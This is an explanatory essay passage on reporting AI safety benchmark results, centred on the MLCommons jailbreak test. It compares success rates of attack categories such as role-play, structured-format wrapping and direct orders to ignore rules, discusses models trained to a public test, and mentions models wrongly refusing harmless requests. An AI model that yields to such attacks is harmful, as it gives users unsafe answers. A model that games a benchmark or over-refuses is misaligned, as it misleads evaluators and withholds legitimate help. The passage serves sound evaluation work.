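The strongest argument against using stability alone is that the result depends heavily on how the evaluator changes the prompts. In the MLCommons test, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. An evaluator could therefore report a rate above 32% or below 15% for the same models by choosing different categories. Maple and colleagues point out that the low figure for encodings may also mean that some models couldn't decode the requests.

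MLCommons (2026) argues that jailbreak tests without a common structure are hard to defend, and in February it published a classification of attacks by how they work. Version 1.0 was meant to include at least one attack from each of the eight categories, which makes it harder to pick only easy ones. But the classification doesn't include weights for averaging the categories, and attacks within a category can differ greatly. For each attack, Maple and colleagues also chose the settings that succeeded most often against three trial models. This is sensible for a test of resistance, but the resulting average doesn't describe a typical attack.

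Evaluators can reduce the problem of agreeing on the right mixture of perturbations by reporting a separate result for each kind. Readers who care about translation can then look at the translation result. Ordinary rewordings should be reported separately from attacks.

#### Training to the test

Once a benchmark's prompts are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and this can distort both measures. A model can memorise the right response to a test request, which affects held-out accuracy, and it can learn to recognise a jailbreak template, which affects measured stability. Learning to recognise a template may do more damage if it leads the model to refuse harmless requests that use it.

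MLCommons keeps its attack prompts, its choice of attacks and the details of its judge secret, but lets authorised reviewers examine them. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune models to the benchmark and keeps working attacks from the public. It also prevents most readers from checking whether a transformed prompt is still the same request, or whether the judge labelled the answer correctly. Independent reviewers could publish error rates for the transformations and the labels without revealing the prompts.

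MLCommons keeps its test attacks hidden but takes them all from existing work, so developers can train against the same techniques without seeing the test. A model's score therefore measures its resistance to known attacks, which is useful but doesn't establish resistance to attacks in general. A benchmark that held back whole kinds of rewording, and replaced them from time to time, would provide better evidence of resistance to new kinds.

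#### Ordinary users and attackers

Which figure a report should lead with depends mainly on which users the claim is about. MLCommons described the plain requests in version 0.5 of its benchmark as representing a naïve user who isn't attacking the system. For a claim about such users, the pass rate should come first, preferably averaged over the wordings that people actually use. A school or hospital can learn little about how often its staff will see an unsafe answer from an hour-long search for one phrasing that breaks the model.

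The pass rate on plain requests can be a badly misleading measure of how well a model resists attackers. Models gave unsafe answers to only 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime, but attacks raised this rate more than tenfold on average, which can still understate the success rate of someone who tries every attack. A better headline figure would be the union rate, the share of requests for which at least one attack on a stated list succeeds. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI instead ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably.

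Most public chatbots serve both groups, so their developers make both claims, whether or not they state them separately. This is the main reason to report both measures rather than one. Reports should give the pass rate on plain requests and the union rate on the same requests, along with the over-refusal rate on harmless requests in the same wordings. They can add a resilience gap, but it can't replace any of these figures.
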